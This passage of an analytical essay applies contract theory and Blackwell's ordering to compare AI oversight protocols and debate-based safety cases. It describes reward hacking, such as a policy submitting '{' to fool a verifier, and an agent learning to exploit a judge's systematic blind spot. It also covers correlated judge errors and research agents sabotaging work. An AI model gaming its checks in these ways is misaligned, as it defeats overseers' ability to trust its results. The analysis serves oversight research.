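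### Ranking protocols by the incentives they can provide

The informativeness principle shows when adding a signal helps, but a developer may have to choose between two signals. Grossman and Hart (1983) supplied a framework for comparing them. The principal picks an action for the agent to take, then looks for the cheapest payments that make that action the agent's best choice. If one experiment about the action dominates another, the principal can add noise to the dominant experiment's results to imitate the other's, and keep the same payment scheme. The agent then faces the same incentives, so the dominant experiment is at least as good for the principal.

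Blackwell dominance, however, is a stronger condition than the principal needs. It covers every possible decision, whereas a principal uses information only to influence an action (Kim 1995). Kim's weaker criterion compares experiments by the proportional change in each signal's probability when effort rises slightly above the intended level. If these changes are more spread out under one experiment than under another, in the sense of a mean-preserving spread, the principal can pay less to motivate the agent under the first.

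Kim's criterion and the informativeness principle both rely on the *first-order approach*, a shortcut that checks only that the agent can't gain by changing effort slightly. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) notes this about Holmström's informativeness principle. The shortcut fits reward hacking poorly, because replacing a solution with "{" is a large reduction in effort.

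Chen avoids the shortcut by allowing any change of action, including random mixtures. The resulting order is the one described earlier for decisions with two actions. One experiment ranks above another exactly when the principal can use it to bring about every action they could bring about with the other. This is because an agent weighs the average value of the payments for each action against the action's cost, and the better experiment can reproduce those averages. The better experiment can also bring about the chosen action at no greater cost to the principal, because its ratios between the signal probabilities for different actions are more spread out, which makes it easier to deter the agent from choosing another action. Matching the averages wouldn't guarantee this by itself, since the principal and the agent may have different attitudes to risk.

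If the policy has only two possible actions, this order is the same as Blackwell's, so the step check in the derivation example ranks above the answer check in both orders. With three or more actions, this order can rank pairs that Blackwell's leaves unranked.

Chen's result requires payments to stay within fixed limits, which suits training because rewards usually lie in a fixed range. It also requires the agent's utility to be the value of the payment minus the cost of the action. Without this second condition, even Blackwell dominance may not be enough, and Chen cites a counterexample by Gjesdal (1982).

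### Where the analogy with training fails

**In the economic models, the agent dislikes effort and risk.** It needs a reason to work because work is unpleasant, and paying it for results is costly because that exposes it to risk. A policy has no equivalent of either dislike, except where the developer adds something like a length penalty. If a policy simply found the behaviour with the highest average reward, even the answer check's lead of 0.05 would be enough to favour derivations. Real training also depends on which behaviour is easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues found signs that skill at persuading a judge generalises more easily than skill at mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem.

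In economics, a principal can align a risk-neutral agent's interests with its own by letting the agent keep the whole profit in return for a fixed fee. This works only if the profit is observable. For an overseer, the equivalent of profit is the true quality of the work, which the judge is trying to estimate.

Holmström's principal knows every action the agent could take and how likely each outcome is under each action, but a developer doesn't know what the policy can do. To use this theory against reward hacking, the developer would need to list every trick the policy might discover, with the probability of each outcome under it. The fine-tuned verifier looked better because the researchers' first test didn't include the "{" trick.

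**Adding noise can do harm in training.** The proof that a dominant experiment is at least as good assumes that the principal can add noise to it and choose payments freely, but most developers simply use the verdict as the reward. They could add noise to imitate a safer protocol, but only if they knew which one was safer, and the noise would also slow learning.

The basic economic model also has only one kind of effort, so the agent can't neglect one task to look good on another. Holmström now considers this a serious limitation and argues that firms should often avoid strong financial incentives. His example is Wells Fargo, where managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

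## What would a ranking justify?

Suppose a developer has established that protocol A dominates protocol B. For instance, A might accept 90% of correct functions and 30% of wrong ones, while B accepts 70% and 40%. If the two cost the same and the developer will use only one of them, dropping B is safe, because A is at least as good whatever the stakes and however many functions are wrong.

This conclusion holds only for the judge who produced those rates, the same state (whether the function is correct) and the same kind of function. Jiang and colleagues found that the order of two protocols reversed with stronger judges, and training a model on the verdicts can also change the rates. Most other conclusions a developer might draw from the ranking need a further premise.

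### Is the better protocol worth its price?

Blackwell's order shows which protocol is better, but not by how much. Suppose half the functions are wrong, merging a correct one gains $100, and merging a wrong one loses $100. Following A earns $30 per function on average, and following B earns $15. If A takes 20 more minutes of a programmer's time, at $60 an hour, it costs $20 more than B. That is more than the extra $15 it earns, so B is the better choice. If the stakes were ten times as high, A would earn $150 more than B, and the extra $20 would be worth paying.

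Le Cam's deficiency limits how much more anyone should pay for A than for B. B's deficiency relative to A is 0.167, and the best and worst outcomes here differ by $200, so the limit is about $33 per function.

Economists often assume that a more informative experiment costs more. *On the Monotonicity of Information Costs* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) works out what this requires of a cost function. For accept-or-reject verdicts about two states, the cost must rise with the strength of an acceptance and with the strength of a rejection, which are the two factors in the dominance test. The assumption makes sense for a well-informed buyer, who would never pay more for a less informative experiment when they could buy the more informative one and ignore part of its result. Actual prices don't have to follow this rule, though. A test suite that runs for a few cents may dominate an hour of a tired programmer's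 reading, and then the developer can drop the reading without knowing the stakes, which matter only when the dominated protocol is cheaper.

Costs can also affect which check should come first. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) adapts an example by Greenshtein, which we retell here with functions. Suppose 80% of functions are correct, and merging a wrong one loses ten times as much as merging a correct one gains. One check is right 75% of the time, another is right two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with both checks should merge only the functions that both accept, so they can stop as soon as one check rejects.

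If the stronger check goes first, 65% of functions go on to the second check. If the weaker one goes first, only 60% do, because it rejects more of the correct functions, which are the majority. The final decisions are the same either way, so if every second check causes the same small delay, the developer should start with the weaker check, even though the stronger one dominates it.

### Does the ranking survive another check?

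Developers rarely rely on a single check. A protocol that dominates another when each is used alone is not always the better choice when combined with a test suite or a second judge.

Suppose a testing tool prints "1" or "0" for each function. A fair coin decides each time whether 1 means "pass" or "fail", and a separate log records the coin. The printout shows 1 half the time for correct and wrong functions alike, so on its own it is useless. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time dominates it. But the log changes the order:

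| Evidence | Right without the log | Right with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 60% | 60% |
| Printout | 50% | 100% |

(Half the functions are wrong, and the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the coin.)

A developer who had dropped the printout because of the ranking would have lost a perfect check. The example follows one in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010), which calls two signals *complements* if, in every decision, each is worth at least as much when the other is available as when it is not. With two states and two possible results per signal, this happens exactly when one signal can reverse the meaning of the other. The paper compares such signals to an enemy's coded messages and the code, which are useless separately.

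The faulty test that Elasky and colleagues found is a less artificial case, from software. It accepted nine dates where the task called for ten. Failing a test is normally bad news about a function, but failing that one is good news. An audit of the tests gives no information about any particular function, yet it can reverse what a failure means.

The ranking can also change, without any reversal of meaning, when the critics are used alongside another check. Suppose half of the wrong functions have a sorting bug, which makes them lose unsorted bookings, and the other half have some other bug. The developer already runs a test suite that catches all the other bugs and none of the sorting bugs. One critic catches the same bugs as the suite, and a second catches 60% of the sorting bugs and no others. Neither critic nor the suite rejects a correct function. Alone, the first critic accepts 50%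 of wrong functions and the second accepts 70%, so the first dominates. Alongside the suite, the first critic adds nothing, so 50% of wrong functions still get through, compared with 20% with the second critic.

### Which rankings are safe to combine?

Acceptance rates alone don't show how two protocols' results coincide on individual functions. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) characterises when one signal is at least as valuable as another for every decision, whatever other signals are available. The condition, called *reveal-or-refine*, is that each result of the better signal either settles the state or shows what the other signal's result would have been.

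Rankings that come from deleting part of a transcript meet this condition. Anyone who has read a whole debate has also read its opening statements, so no further evidence can make the opening statements alone more useful than the whole debate. The opening statements must come from that same debate, because a second run might open differently.

The ranking of A above B does not meet the condition. A's verdict never settles whether a function is correct, so B's verdict would always have to be deducible from A's. That is impossible with these rates, even if B is just A with a quarter of its verdicts flipped at random. To see what could go wrong, suppose an auditor later records whether B's verdict was right, but not the verdict itself. Someone with B's verdict and the audit knows whether the function is correct, while someone with A's verdict and the audit is still unsure.

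More generally, if neither of a protocol's two verdicts is ever conclusive, the protocol can rank above another accept-or-reject protocol in this stronger order only if the other protocol's verdict can always be predicted from its own. Measured acceptance rates will almost never support such a ranking. Whitmeyer and Williams show that for checks that arrive over time, reveal-or-refine has to hold at every step. When it does, the reversal in their example, where the weaker check should go first, cannot happen.

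A developer might avoid this difficulty by designing protocols so that each better one contains the worse ones. Such a design exists for any two experiments where one dominates the other, but Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) show in *Information Hierarchies* that for some larger collections, no design does this for all the ranked pairs at once.

If a user picks only one protocol for each decision, as in Wang's theorem on choosing among several experiments, it doesn't matter whether the protocols make the same mistakes. The theorem can justify keeping both A and C available for different users, but not running both on the same function.

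### What do shared mistakes do to stacked checks?

Suppose one check is right 80% of the time and another is right 60% of the time, on correct and wrong functions alike. The first dominates the second. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, study what the second can add, which depends entirely on how the mistakes overlap. With half the functions wrong, their examples include these:

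| How the mistakes overlap | How often the checks agree | Right when they agree | First check right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second copies the first, with random errors | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| The mistakes are independent | 56% | 86% | 73% |
| The second disagrees only when the first is right | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| The checks are never wrong together | 40% | 100% | 67% |

The checks' separate acceptance rates are the same in every row. In the first row, the second check is worthless to anyone who has the first. In the third row, the first check is right whenever the two disagree. A user who needs to be 95% sure before merging would gain from the second check in the last two rows, but not in the first two.

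Cheng and Börgers prove that some pattern with more frequent disagreement always dominates independence. So a developer choosing a second judge should look for one that tends to be right where the first is wrong, not just one whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

Language models tend towards the opposite pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of answers where the better one was known. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert a correlation ρ among *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges,

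*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 here. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, although they come from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

To see what this could mean for oversight, suppose two checks each accept 30% of wrong functions, and the developer merges only what both accept. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of wrong functions get through. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

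0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 21%.

When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. The effective number is another single score, so it can't establish dominance. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall, which raises the effective number, even as the majority's decisions get worse.

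*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. On a second set of sentences, the models' majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single model.

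This last result is consistent with Blackwell, because the full list of nine votes dominates any one vote but the majority verdict need not. In Kohli's tests, though, replacing the majority vote with standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when those methods had access to the right answers.

A judge may also share mistakes with the model it is checking, which is worse for oversight than sharing mistakes with another judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judge models accept wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answers themselves. They therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

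### Does the ranking answer a finer question?

A ranking of protocols for judging whether answers are right can fail when a developer uses it to choose a protocol for judging whether the reasoning is sound. In the training example, the answer check identifies right answers perfectly, but it accepts them whether they were derived or guessed. It is the better choice for a user who only wants the number, but someone who plans to reuse the method on the next problem may need the step check.

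A ranking for the finer question carries over to the coarser one. If one check dominates another when the state includes both whether the answer is right and the method used, it also dominates when the state is only whether the answer is right, because every decision about the answer is also a decision about the finer state. In each check's table, the row for "right answer" is a weighted average of the rows for right answers by derivation and right answers by guessing, and the noise that turns one check's fine rows into the other's also turns its averages into the other's. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) states the result in general form.

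However, a more detailed definition of the state can be less useful, because dominance is rarer with more states and the developer may end up with no ranking at all. The state has to separate any two cases that call for different actions, but it can leave out distinctions that would never change what the developer does.

### Could a ranking support a safety case?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger it covers in most detail is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in a paper. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

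The developers train the agent through debate and continue training it while it is in use. The argument that it is safe has four main claims, and a ranking of oversight protocols would bear on only one of them:

| Claim | What it mainly needs | What a ranking would add |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Evidence that the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | Nothing |
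| An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases | A sound protocol and reliable judges | Some support for the choice of judging method |
| The share of mistakes stays below a limit ε during use | Frequent retraining on the agent's real work | Nothing |
| Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Nothing |

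For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that would be impractical to run, in which debaters produce every possible argument and a simulated human judge assesses each line of debate. The developer has to show that real debates give nearly the same results as this process, and that its results are mostly true even after small disturbances. Showing the first requires a protocol that still works when debaters make flawed arguments that are hard to refute. Showing the second requires, among other things, limited systematic error both in people's judgments of the final statements and in the simulated judge's imitation of those people.

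Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about the human judges. A ranking from such trials could help the developer decide how to present statements to the judges, for example with or without a critique. The ranking would not show how accurately the simulation imitates people, and a simulated judge might misrepresent them on purpose.

A ranking would not even fully describe the human judges' errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Suppose one judge accepts a random 5% of wrong answers, while another accepts only the wrong answers that contain a certain trick, which are also 5% of wrong answers. If both accept all correct answers, they have the same table and are equal in Blackwell's order. But an agent can learn to use the trick in all its wrong answers, while it can't learn to exploit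 the first judge's random errors. To distinguish the two judges, the state would have to include whether an answer contains the trick, as with the polished mistakes in the training example.

The sketch also includes a final check in which the developers run *n* debates about the finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. As with any repeated check, the extra debates add little if a false paper passes because of a blind spot in the judge.

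### Better than another protocol, or good enough?

A safety case needs a limit on the number of mistakes, which even a perfect ranking doesn't provide. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and successful sabotage requires 20 bad ones. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every mistake is a deliberate step towards sabotage. If training with one protocol leaves the agent with a mistake rate of 4% and training with another leaves it with 8%, the agent makes about 40 or 80 bad actions per run, respectively. The first protocol is better, but both totals exceed 20, so neither protocol is good enough.

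If sabotage required 100 bad actions instead, both protocols would keep the average below the threshold, and the developer might reasonably choose the cheaper one. This also assumes that separate runs can't coordinate, since otherwise bad actions could add up across runs.

These mistake rates also depend on what the agent learned from the verdicts, so they are not the acceptance rates used to rank protocols. Buhl and colleagues leave open what level of systematic error is "low enough", and conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

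A ranking may be more useful before anyone writes the final argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after it has been developed. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find ways of reducing harm. A developer choosing between two ways of judging debates can use a ranking even if neither is good enough for deployment yet.

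Showing that a system is good enough requires direct measurement, which can take a lot of human time. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than 1% of the time, a developer would need to check about 299 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. Buhl and colleagues consider research tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days each. If checking an answer took as long as doing the task, 299 checks would take roughly 6 to 18 person-years.

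Model judges can save only part of this work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.
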